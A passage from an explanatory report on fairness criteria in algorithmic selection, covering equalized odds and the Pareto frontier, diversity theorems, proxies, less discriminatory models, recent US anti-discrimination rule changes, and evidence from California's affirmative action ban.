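| A policy on the frontier | 40 | 96.5 |

The last policy beats equalized odds on both goals. The college admits ten more students from group A and expects slightly more graduates.

The general proof also relies on this lack of free choices. Equal opportunity and the number of places together fix both cut-offs, so at most one policy could satisfy equalized odds and still be on the frontier. A slight change to the population could move some of the people who would not graduate from one side of a cut-off to the other and leave everyone else where they were. Equal opportunity would be unaffected, so the same policy would still be the only candidate. But the two groups' false positive rates would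 change, and they would match again only by coincidence.

"Almost always" has a technical meaning here. The two rates do match in some populations, but such populations are as rare as drawing exactly 0.5 at random from the numbers between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that applicants' values vary smoothly, without the lumps in the example.

The theorem covers two other criteria. Conditional principal fairness requires equal admission rates across racial groups among people who have the same prospects of graduating if admitted and the same prospects of graduating, perhaps from another college, if rejected. Path-specific fairness requires that being of a different race would not, on average, have changed an applicant's chance of admission through certain routes, such as schooling and test scores.

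Some versions of path-specific fairness require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. Under these criteria, an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the best chance, this is possible only if all of those people also have the maximum chance. If that applicant might have had any test score in the other group, then everyone in that group must have the maximum chance. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining applicants, so they must have it too. The result would not hold if a change of race shifted every test score by the same amount, which Corbett-Davies and Goel think unlikely.

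### Criteria that can reach the frontier

Demographic parity and predictive equality each impose one requirement, which the college can meet with its one free choice. A policy that satisfies either of them can therefore be on the frontier, as in the example. Equal opportunity also imposes one requirement, so a policy that satisfies it can be on the frontier too.

Even a single fairness requirement can reduce diversity, however. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined a programme that gives extra care to patients who are likely to have high medical costs. Without a constraint, the algorithm missed a smaller share of the high-cost Black patients than of the high-cost white patients. Equal opportunity requires these shares to be equal, so it meant a stricter standard for Black patients. The programme would have enrolled fewer Black patients and fewer high-cost patients overall. Among women aged 25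 to 34, the algorithm missed a larger share of the high-cost Black patients, so equalising the shares brought more Black patients into the programme.

A similar problem affects counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. If the target group's chances of graduating are lower throughout, its rejected applicants are weaker on average than those of the other group. To equalize the shares, a college would have to reject stronger applicants from the target group, even though it wants to admit more of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that in this case, for one common family of score distributions, another policy is better on both goals.

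### The admissions simulation

Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated the theory with a million hypothetical applicants competing for 250,000 college places. A third belonged to the target group, which had fewer educational opportunities. With the constants they chose, the average test score is 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. Half of the target group would graduate if admitted, compared with about two thirds of the others. The college measured preparation by the estimated probability of graduating, given test score and race.

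The calculations covered every combination of preparation and diversity that a college could achieve while meeting any one of five criteria, and all of them fell short of the frontier. Two of the criteria allowed only the lottery. A college that held the lottery would draw about a third of its class from the target group. Admitting the strongest quarter of each group would give it the same mix with much better-prepared students.

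Because the applicants are invented, the simulation shows how the criteria can fail, and real colleges could lose much more or much less.

### How much does the theorem rule out?

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which may be tiny. It also applies only to exact equality, while most real rules allow some tolerance. Corbett-Davies and Goel believe the spirit of their criticism carries over to approximate rules, but it need not. In the example, a college that admits 30 people from A and 80 from B is on the frontier. Its true positive rates are 60% and 63%, and its false positive rates are 10% and 5%. This policy satisfies a rule that allows gaps of five points, so under that rule the college would lose nothing beyond what it already gives up for diversity.

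The winning policies use group membership openly, which American colleges have not been allowed to do with race since 2023. That restriction is a weak defence of equalized odds, because a college usually needs to know each applicant's group to satisfy that criterion too.

Someone may also value a fair procedure for its own sake, even if a different procedure would produce better totals. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this position is coherent, and that fair procedures might earn trust and so lead to better results later. But they object that people who propose formal criteria have often not explained which ethical principle the criteria express. That objection seems right about equalized odds, because it is hard to name a principle of fair procedure that requires a college to reject 28 applicants with a 0.95 chance while admitting 8 from the same group with a 0.45 chance.

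The proof is also incomplete because it assumes that the college values applicants for characteristics it can observe, such as test scores. A college may instead value those characteristics only because they predict graduation, and its utility then depends on how they are related to graduation. In that case, Corbett-Davies and Goel have proved the result for equalized odds only for particular families of distributions, though they expect it to hold more widely.

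### Reasons for wanting diversity

The weight λ can stand for quite different reasons, and most of them call for a different formula.

A medical school may want doctors who will work where doctors are scarce. Each student contributes to this goal separately, so the school can add up the benefit student by student. If 30% of students from group A and 10% from group B would work in such areas, and the school values one such doctor as much as one extra graduate, membership of group A is worth a bonus of 0.2 graduates. But membership is only a stand-in for the likelihood of working in these areas. If the school could predict that likelihood for each applicant, it would give a larger bonus to someone from group B with firm plans to work in one of these areas than to someone from group A with no such plans.

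A college may instead want its class to represent the population, as an end in itself. The value of another student from group A then falls as the group's share rises. Suppose the college values each of the first 33 students from A (30% of the class) at an extra 0.4 and places no extra value on any after that. It admits 33 students from A and expects about 99 graduates from the whole class. If it valued every student from A at an extra 0.4, it would admit 50 of them and expect about 93 graduates.

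Diversity can also hedge against errors in the scores. Suppose a selector's prediction errors each have a variance of 1. The errors for two people from the same group have a correlation of 0.2, because one misjudgement can affect them both, while errors for people from different groups are unrelated. If the selector chooses ten people from one group, the total error has a variance of 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28. With five from each of two groups, the variance is 10 + 40 × 0.2 = 18, and the average result is the same.

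Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying conformal selections*, apply a formula to this kind of choice that the economist Harry Markowitz devised for investment portfolios:

value = number selected − (γ/2) × total similarity among those selected.

The total similarity corresponds to the variance, and γ measures the selector's aversion to it. At γ = 0.1, the ten people from one group are worth 8.6 and the mixed ten are worth 9.1. Hedging would favour group B if most of the people selected were from group A, whether or not group B was disadvantaged. A selector who cares only about the average result has no reason to hedge.

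Finally, people may achieve more in a mixed group. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and Goel, mentions that a diverse student body may benefit all students, which would justify different standards for different groups. Under this argument, an applicant's value depends on who else the college selects and what they can do together, so a fixed bonus can at best approximate that value.

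### Do diverse teams beat able ones?

The claim that diverse groups perform better often rests on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. *Great minds think different*, an article on gene editing, cites their paper for the view that a group of people who think in different ways often solves a complex problem better than an equally large group of brilliant people with similar outlooks.

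In the Hong-Page model, a problem has several solutions, some better than others. Each solver starts from one of them and either moves to a better one or gets stuck. Team members take turns until none of them can improve the solution. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions and three solvers.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
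|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a (stuck) | b |
| b | 0.5 | b (stuck) | c | b (stuck) |
| c | 0.75 | d | c (stuck) | c (stuck) |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If every starting solution is equally likely, solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 and the others reach 0.69, so solver 1 is the best individual. But a team of copies of solver 1 also averages 0.75, because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81 because their methods differ, so one can move from a to b and the other from b to c.

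The theorem generalizes this. Hong and Page assume an unlimited supply of copies of every solver, so in a large enough pool the top performers are all copies of the best solver and get stuck at the same solutions. A large random team contains every type of solver. Hong and Page also assume that some type can improve on any solution short of the best, so the random team always finds the best solution.

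The result depends largely on the copies. If there were only one of each solver, a team chosen for ability would be solver 1 with either solver 2 or solver 3, who tie for second place. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, but solvers 1 and 3 do no better than solver 1 alone, because solver 3 can't improve on the points where solver 1 stops. Adding a different solver therefore helps only if that solver can go on where the others get stuck.

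The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem in 2014. According to Romaniega, she used examples to show how simple the result is, questioned the role of the simulations, and pointed out that the theorem fails without an unstated assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Replies by Kuehn in 2017 and Singer in 2019 mainly defended the simulations. Singer argued that the random teams did well in them because of their diversity rather than their randomness.

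Romaniega extends the criticism by removing assumptions one at a time, and finds cases where diverse groups no longer outperform more able ones. A similar theorem without the copies has the opposite conclusion, that more able groups do better. The criticism of the original seems sound, but the new theorem's conclusion also depends on its assumptions. Neither theorem shows how often real teams resemble its model. Both are about differences in how people solve problems, so an employer who wants to apply the original to race or sex needs separate evidence that people from different groups bring different methods to the job.

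*Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* reports that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity on group performance. The effect seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, and that ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems. For decision-making and creative work, it is often unclear which matters more.

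How an organisation arranges people may matter as well. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found in simulations that it was best to mix people with different abilities. But people with different knowledge did better in the long run when those who knew similar things worked close together, because this preserved a wider range of knowledge across the network. An employer could therefore hire a diverse workforce to improve performance and still lose some of the benefit by mixing people with different knowledge in every team.

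### A diverse shortlist with a guarantee

Dropping some strong candidates to make a shortlist more diverse raises the share of weak ones left on it. Nair and colleagues designed a method that limits the expected share of selected people who turn out to be unsuitable (the false discovery rate) to a maximum the selector sets, such as 20%.

The method starts from an existing one, conformal selection, that uses records of past candidates whose results are known. Suppose an employer has records of 125 past candidates and 45 new applicants, and a model scores them all. Above some cut-off there are 12 new applicants, 10 men and 2 women, and 3 past candidates who turned out to be unsuitable. A cautious estimate of the number of unsuitable people among the 12 is

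45 × (1 + 3) / (125 + 1) = 1.43.

To keep 1.43 below 20% of the shortlist, the employer must select at least 8 people, but it can choose any 8 of the 12. If it keeps both women and 6 of the men, the share of women rises from 17% to 25%.

A stricter cut-off might allow a more diverse list, but the employer cannot try every cut-off and keep the one that gives the most diverse list, because that would break the guaranteed limit on unsuitable people. Nair and colleagues therefore start at the standard method's cut-off and tighten it step by step. At each step, the algorithm can use the number of past candidates among the remaining top scorers, but not which ones they are. It stops when further tightening is not expected to increase diversity. They prove that the limit on unsuitable people holds for any stopping rule that uses only this information.

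The test used a public recruitment dataset of 215 candidates and a model without access to gender, with results averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. The method's shortlists were more balanced between men and women than the standard method's at every limit tested, and the gain was largest when the limit was loose. In some cases, however, the shortlists were substantially shorter. The diverse list is always a subset of the standard one at the same limit, so it can never contain more suitable people and will usually contain fewer. The method therefore loses statistical power, which here means the share of suitable candidates it finds.

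A selector can make up for a shorter diverse shortlist by allowing a larger share of unsuitable people on it. In three of six simulated settings, the diverse shortlists became at least as long as the standard ones when the limit on that share was 35% instead of 5%. The method also needs many candidates. With only 100 new applicants in the simulations, it made little or no difference to diversity in many settings.

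The hiring test is also weak because its dataset records who was hired but not how well they worked, so "suitable" meant that earlier recruiters had hired the person. If those recruiters were biased, the guarantee limits how far the method can depart from their judgement, and selecting someone they had wrongly rejected would count as an error.

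## Which ways of reducing a disparity cost least?

A selector that wants more people from a disadvantaged group can set a separate cut-off for that group, favour a trait that is common in it, switch to another model, find out more about some applicants, or add places. These methods can produce similar intakes at very different costs.

### An explicit cut-off and a proxy

Suppose a college has 100 places and 600 applicants.

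| Chance of graduating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 240 |

If graduation is its only goal, the college admits every applicant with a 0.9 chance of graduating and expects 90 graduates. Twenty of these students come from group A, and the college would like 30. If it can take group membership into account, it admits ten people from A with a 0.8 chance in place of ten from B with a 0.9 chance, and expects 89 graduates. Given what the college knows about its applicants, no other way of admitting 30 students from A would produce more expected graduates.

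Suppose instead that the college may not consider group membership, but may favour applicants from a poor district. Whatever their chance of graduating, 60% of applicants from group A and 10% from group B live there. Among applicants with a 0.8 chance, the district has 12 people from A and 8 from B. To make room for all 20, the college turns away 20 of the 80 applicants at 0.9 who live elsewhere, chosen by lot. On average, 2 of them are from A and 18 from B. The intake is then 30 from A and 70 from B, as before, but the college expects only 88 graduates.

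The proxy doubles the loss because it is inaccurate. Only 60% of the people admitted because of the proxy belong to group A, as do 10% of the people they displace, so each swap adds half a member of group A on average and the college needs 20 swaps instead of 10. If applicants' chances varied smoothly, the difference would be larger. By the small-shift formula, twice as many swaps would then produce four times the loss in a population with the same make-up near the cut-off.

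*Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2003) estimated this loss from data on students at several selective American colleges. In the short run, the loss was four to five times as large under policies that ignored race as under policies that considered it openly. A revision, *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (Fryer, Loury and Yuret, 2006), estimated that the extra loss was comparable to what colleges would lose by ignoring standardised test scores. As in the example, the loss arises because colleges that ignore race give less weight to academic traits that predict performance and more to social traits that stand in for race.

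"Short run" here means that applicants' traits do not change. Over a longer period, families could move into the favoured district, which would make it a worse proxy. Liang and colleagues cite earlier models in which organisations banned from considering group identity rely on proxies and end up with a less able and less diverse intake. They also cite Ellison and Pathak, who measured the loss from using geographic proxies in Chicago's exam schools.

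Ignoring group membership can reduce utility even for a selector with no diversity goal, if membership helps to predict the outcome. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults, assuming that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model without race and ethnicity gave some Asian patients a risk of 1.15%, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a screening that would have benefited them, and about 9% of white patients were screened when they would have been better off without it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that there may be reasons to leave race out, such as the risk of encouraging beliefs in inborn racial differences, but want those who do so to acknowledge the loss of utility.

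Based on results like these, Gans (2025), *Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches*, advises selectors to predict as accurately as possible using everything they know, including group membership, and then pursue diversity through a separate cut-off for each group. Gans draws on a proof by Rambachan and colleagues that, under reasonable conditions, a selector with the most accurate prediction can match any result that a restricted prediction would produce, and may do better. The avoidable loss therefore comes from restricting the prediction. Gans presents this approach as the economists' alternative to the computer scientists' constraints, but the best policy under one such constraint, demographic parity, also combines an accurate prediction with a cut-off for each group.

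### A different model that predicts equally well

Two models may each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, but not the same 100. One of them may then select many more people from group A than the other while being equally accurate. Researchers call this model multiplicity. A selector using the model with the larger disparity can switch to the other without losing accuracy, because its current model is not on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and disparity.

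Someone who challenges a firm's selection process in an American court can defeat a defence of business necessity by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as a model that meets the firm's needs with a smaller disparity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that the conflict between accuracy and equal selection rates rules out such a model only if the firm already predicts extremely well.

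The bank with 200 applicants shows why. Of its applicants, 62 in group A and 74 in group B would repay. A bank that could foresee who would repay would lend to exactly those 136 people and earn 136 units. To equalise the lending rates, it would do best to refuse 12 good borrowers in group B, which would cost 12 units, since lending to 12 defaulters in group A would cost 48. It would then earn 124 units, compared with the 45 the actual bank earned.

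However, that rule requires knowing who will repay. With only high and low scores to go on, the bank lost 15 units under demographic parity. The result shows that a fairer and equally profitable rule is possible in principle, but, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, it does not mean that anyone can find a model that achieves this.

The best alternative is also hard to compute. Suppose a bank sorts its applicants into types that it cannot divide further, and accepting each type affects both profit and the gap between the groups. The bank wants to accept a combination of types that keeps profit at its present level and shrinks the gap. With 50 types there are about a quadrillion combinations, and each further type doubles the number. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively as types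 are added. But they also prove that a bank with full information about its applicants can quickly find a rule very close to the best one. If the law demands an alternative only when it would be a significant improvement, the difficulty of finding the very best one is a weak reason for not looking for one.

The more serious problem is that an improvement may vanish on new data. A rule could select exactly those past applicants who succeeded, and every later applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the past records and have no gap between groups among the later applicants, but it would be useless. More realistic models can fail in the same way, by fitting chance patterns in the data they were built on. Developers guard against this by testing a model on data they did not use to build it, but by the time of a lawsuit the challenger may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude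 that a court cannot rely on measured performance alone. It must also ask whether one could reasonably expect the alternative to be as accurate in future, with a significantly smaller gap, and should be suspicious if the alternative is much more complex than the original.

A challenger also has data that the firm lacked when it chose its model. Two models may look identical during development, but a year of real applicants may show that the one the firm rejected had the smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court deciding whether the firm did wrong should use only the data available when the firm made its choice. The later data also count in deciding which model the firm should use from now on.

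They also tried a simple search. They trained models repeatedly on random resamples of the data, or with different random starting numbers, tried up to 100 of them at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one part of the data, and tested it on another. They compared it with the average of the models tried, and measured utility as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate. On American census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, the results were:

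| Type of model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 |
| Random forest | Random starting number | −0.6 points | +0.013 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the decision tree's loss of utility. The random forest, the most accurate model type, improved on both measures, but its gap narrowed by only a point or less. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 people and a very small initial gap, no change was significant. So in some cases the search narrowed the gap without a significant loss of utility, but the gains were modest.

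The search often missed the fairest model. On the census data, the random forest that looked fairest in the first test was also the fairest of those tried when tested on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. On the credit data, this happened less than 2% of the time for every type of model. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

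A firm also usually has outcome data only for the people it selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test for that situation. Like Liu and Molinari's test described earlier, it checks whether a model is on the frontier, starting from the assumption that no less discriminatory alternative exists. With little data, the test will therefore tend to favour the firm, even if a better model exists.

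### Finding out more about some applicants

A selector may pass over members of a group because it knows little about them, and the remedy is then to learn more about them. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a public lender with $2,000 and 13 applicants for $400 loans. Five applicants have full credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no credit history. Loans to four of them would be worth $1,000 each and loans to the other four would be worth nothing, but the lender can tell them apart only by checking, for instance, whether they pay their bills on time. Each check costs $50.

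| Policy | Loans to people with a credit history | Loans to people without | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, highest total value | 5 | 0 | $3,750 |
| No checks, four loans to people without a history | 1 | 4 | $2,750 |
| Check all eight | 0 | 4 | $4,000 |

Without checks, four loans to people with no credit history cost the lender $1,000 of value. With checks, four such loans bring a gain of $250, even though the checks use money that could have funded a fifth loan. Finding one good borrower takes two checks on average, so if a check costs more than about $67, the lender does better making five loans to people with full histories.

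Cai and colleagues show that a lender should check people close to its cut-off, because the result could change the decision for them. Checking everyone would usually be wasteful. For any given cut-offs, the lender can find the best set of people to check by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It does this for many cut-offs and keeps the best result.

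Cai and colleagues tested the method on the German credit data, with people who did not own their homes as the favoured group. The lender had $150,000, a loan cost $1,000 and a check cost $100. When at least $50,000 of the value had to come from the favoured group, the lender achieved a total value of $119,000 with checks and $102,000 without. The experiment probably overstates the gain for an ordinary lender. It assumed that, before any checks, the lender had full information about everybody outside the favoured group but knew only that 60% of those in it were creditworthy. The closer a real case is to that assumption, the more valuable checks are. They would also have helped the agency described earlier that had good records on only one of its two groups.

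### Adding places

The college could also admit ten more people from group A by adding places instead of turning anybody away. How many places it needs to add depends on how it fills them.

- If it may consider group membership, it needs 10 extra places.
- If it favours the poor district, it needs about 17, because 60% of the people at 0.8 there belong to group A.
- If it admits the next applicants in order of merit, it needs 50, because only 20% of the people at 0.8 belong to group A.

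Expanding by merit does not raise group A's share here, because A also makes up 20% of the people at 0.9. It changes the mix only if the group shares just below the line differ from those above it.

Each new student has a 0.8 chance of graduating, so the college has to pay for the extra places but does not get weaker results from those it admits. Whether extra places pay for themselves depends on what was limiting the number. A bank that already lends down to its break-even point loses money on every further loan. A college limited by its buildings, or an agency limited by its budget, may be turning away people it would benefit from selecting. In that case, it can expand without a loss if somebody pays for the capacity.

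Some selection decisions have no limit on places. The United States could screen every adult for diabetes, for example, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues see no reason to move screenings from one group to another. The best policy screens everyone with a risk above 1.5%, which is 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To equalise screening rates at 85%, doctors would have to screen white patients with a risk as low as 1% and refuse Asian patients with a risk of up to 2.5%, which harms people in both groups.

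### Asking people what they would give up

These tools don't determine how much a selector should give up for a more even result. Cai and colleagues trace the whole frontier and let each decision-maker choose a point on it. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) first ask people for their preferences, then calculate the policy that best fits those preferences.

Their example is again rides to court, now with 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. Vietnamese clients there tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. A programme with about $80,000 that bought the most court appearances per dollar would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. A policymaker who dislikes this can choose the policy with the highest value of

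average value of rides and appearances − λ × (each group's spending gap, added up),

where a group's spending gap is the distance between spending on its average member and spending on the average client. The weight λ is the price that the policymaker puts on inequality. The first term can count an appearance for more if the client often meets the police, since a missed court date is more likely to put that person in jail. Because the formula uses plain distances, the problem is another linear program, which a computer solved in one or two seconds for 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five kinds of help.

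Policymakers can find λ by choosing between concrete results. In the Boston simulation described earlier, giving Black residents half the rides instead of 30% reduced court appearances by 20. A policymaker who accepts that trade-off would give up at least one appearance, on average, for each percentage point added to Black residents' share of rides.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans to make a choice of this kind about rides to court. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave about half the rides to Black clients in a town where half the residents were Black, but individuals in both parties differed widely. In a similar poll of 144 people, only 19% chose the policy that produced the most court appearances. Either requiring strict parity or ignoring parity would therefore suit some people and not others. Both polls were small and concerned an imaginary town, and people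 affected by a real programme may want something else.

The method still needs an estimate of how much a ride improves court attendance. In the Santa Clara calculation, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assumed that everyone who gets a ride appears in court, though they cite earlier work in which untargeted rides may not have improved attendance at appointments. In their analysis, a preference for equal spending did not increase the size of experiment that would guarantee a nearly optimal policy. The effect of rides is uncertain, but a policymaker can calculate the spending gap exactly from the policy.

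### What the law allows

When the groups are racial, American law bars the method that loses the least utility in the college example. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had violated the equal protection clause and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act by considering race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but the Court warned them not to use essays to restore the old system. The ruling did not settle whether a college may adopt a neutral rule, such as a preference for applicants from poor districts, to change its racial mix.

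The law of disparate impact, which covers neutral practices with unequal results, is what gives firms a legal reason to look for less discriminatory models. Federal agencies have been abandoning it since Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts, directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

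The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new lending rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It expressly states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, reversing a position that dated from 1977 (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). It also adds prohibitions and conditions for special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to direct credit to disadvantaged groups (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

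Other departments made similar changes in 2026:

- The Transportation Department rescinded part of its civil rights rules in June, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported.
- The Education Department followed in July. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that schools had felt the old standard most in their discipline policies.
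- The health department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The search that Laufer and colleagues tried partly answers this objection, because it uses group membership to compare models but chooses a model that does not use group membership to judge anyone. A critic could reply that the firm still picked the model for its racial results.

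The agencies' change of policy does not repeal the statutes. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the lending law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Most home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, which still allows disparate impact claims, so the rule will probably matter most for credit cards, car finance and unsecured loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue.

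State law matters more as a result. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, and Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey's attorney general among the regulators that have told firms to look for less discriminatory algorithms. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has a legal reason to look for them.

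European Union law keeps the idea of disparate impact, which the American agencies are dropping, and calls it indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids neutral rules that put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage, unless the rules serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It also allows member states to take positive action against existing disadvantages.

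The EU's Court of Justice has limited such action in cases about sex and employment. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, provided that the employer also considers each man individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a sufficiently qualified woman ahead of a better-qualified man. If the college's applicants were job candidates and group A were women, an employer could use sex to decide between two people at 0.9, but could not put a woman at 0.8 ahead of a man at 0.9. With 100 jobs and exactly 100 candidates at 0.9, all of them would be hired, so the tie-break would not add any women.

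## What happened when institutions changed their selection rules?

Most of the losses described so far were calculated by assuming that people's behaviour stays fixed. But some institutions have changed their rules, by choice or because a law required it, and economists have compared results before and after. These studies measure outcomes for different people, so a loss in one is hard to weigh against a gain in another. Some follow students into working life, while others look at a school's entrance scores, an employer's hires or a company's share price.

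### California stops considering race

In the 1990s the University of California had eight undergraduate campuses. Berkeley and Los Angeles (UCLA) were highly selective, while Riverside took every ordinary applicant who met the university's minimum standards. Seven of the eight gave an advantage to minority (Black, Hispanic and Native American) applicants, much like the separate cut-offs in the earlier examples. Berkeley ranked applicants on an index of grades and test scores that ran up to 8,000, and at one point guaranteed a place to minority applicants with at least 6,500 and to everyone else with at least 7,150. Proposition 209, which California voters passed in 1996, ended the practice from the 1998 intake onwards.

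Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209*, followed every Californian who applied to the University of California as a freshman between 1994 and 2002, linking their applications to nationwide college records and California wages. He measured how minority applicants' results changed after the ban on affirmative action, then subtracted the change among white and Asian applicants from the same high schools with similar grades and test scores. This removes the effect of anything that affected all applicants alike, such as the university becoming harder to get into.

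| Result for minority applicants | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | −7.6 points |
| Finished a bachelor's degree, weakest quarter of minority applicants | −4.3 points |
| Earned a science or engineering degree | −1.0 point |
| Earned a graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average wages between ages 24 and 34 | −5% |

Students who no longer got into Berkeley or UCLA went to less selective campuses. There they took the places of minority applicants with lower scores, who went instead to teaching-oriented state universities or community colleges. The figures are averages over all minority applicants, including the many whose college did not change, so the effect on those who moved was larger.

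The wage loss came from Hispanic applicants. The quality of the colleges Black applicants attended fell by a similar amount or more, but Bleemer found no evidence that their wages fell. The estimate for Black applicants is less precise because there were fewer of them.

The ban also deterred about 1,200 Black and Hispanic students a year from applying, a 12–13% drop in applicants from these groups. Most of those deterred would probably have got into at least one campus. The study's wage and degree figures exclude them.

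### Who gained the places?

Affirmative action lowered the average score of admitted students on Berkeley's own index, because the university admitted some applicants with scores of 6,500 ahead of others with 7,000. Bleemer asks whether the applicants it turned away lost as much as those it admitted gained.

To find out, he used another feature of Berkeley's old rules. In 1996 and 1997, Berkeley admitted nearly all white and Asian applicants above a certain index score, and only about half of those just below it. Applicants on either side of the cutoff differed by a few points on a test, so any difference in their later lives should come from access to Berkeley. He found no difference in graduate study or in earnings in their early thirties. Those who missed out mostly went to UCLA, San Diego or a university in another state, which were about as good for their wages.

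This is evidence that the ban took something valuable from minority students and gave little to the applicants admitted in their place. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain from attending Berkeley. They also concern strong applicants with good alternatives, while some of the places that minority students lost were at less selective campuses. A similar comparison at Davis also showed no effect on degrees or wages, although applicants on either side of the admission cutoff there may have differed in other ways.

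The wage result is the weakest part of the study. Minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to others' before the ban. To correct for this, Bleemer ranked each person within the wages of slightly older Californian graduates of the same ethnicity. This removed the earlier trend and left a drop of about one percentile, or roughly $1,900 a year. Judging by how much colleges usually add to earnings, the change in where minority applicants enrolled should have lowered their early-thirties wages by about $1,000 at most, but they fell by over $2,000. Bleemer concludes that minority students had gained more than the average student from a selective campus, but something else may still have been pulling their wages down.

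### The mismatch dispute

Critics of affirmative action argue that it can hurt the students it admits, who might do better at a college where their classmates had similar preparation. Economists call this the mismatch hypothesis. If this hypothesis is right, the most selective colleges had gone past the peak of the outcome curve described earlier, so admitting more minority students lowered the group's average result.

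The best evidence for the mismatch hypothesis, that some minority students would do better at less selective universities, concerns science degrees. *University Differences in the Graduation of Minorities in STEM Fields* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz, 2016) covers students who entered the University of California between 1995 and 1997, before the state's ban on racial preferences in admissions took effect. Among those who planned to study science, 24.6% of minority students and 43.9% of others finished a science degree within five years. At Berkeley, the average minority student was 1.15 standard deviations behind the others in academic preparation.

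Poor preparation would lower graduation rates anywhere, so Arcidiacono and colleagues modelled how the chance of graduating with the same preparation varied between campuses. To account for differences between students that the scores miss, they considered where each student had applied and been accepted. They found that less-prepared minority students at top campuses such as Berkeley would have been more likely to graduate in science at lower-ranked ones such as Riverside. In other subjects, students at almost every level of preparation were more likely to graduate at the top campuses.

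*Affirmative action and university fit* (Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues, 2014) reported that minority graduation rates at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after Proposition 209. It attributed 18% of the rise (about 0.8 points) to better matching, and between 23% and 64% to changes in how universities or students behaved.

Graduation rates can rise in one study and fall in another, depending largely on which students the researcher counts. Suppose 100 minority students enrol at a university before a ban and 60 graduate. After the ban, the 30 weakest students in a similar group go elsewhere, and 9 of them graduate instead of 12. The other 70 still enrol, and 48 graduate, as before. The university's graduation rate for minority students rises from 60% to 69%, but the rate for all 100 students falls from 60% to 57%.

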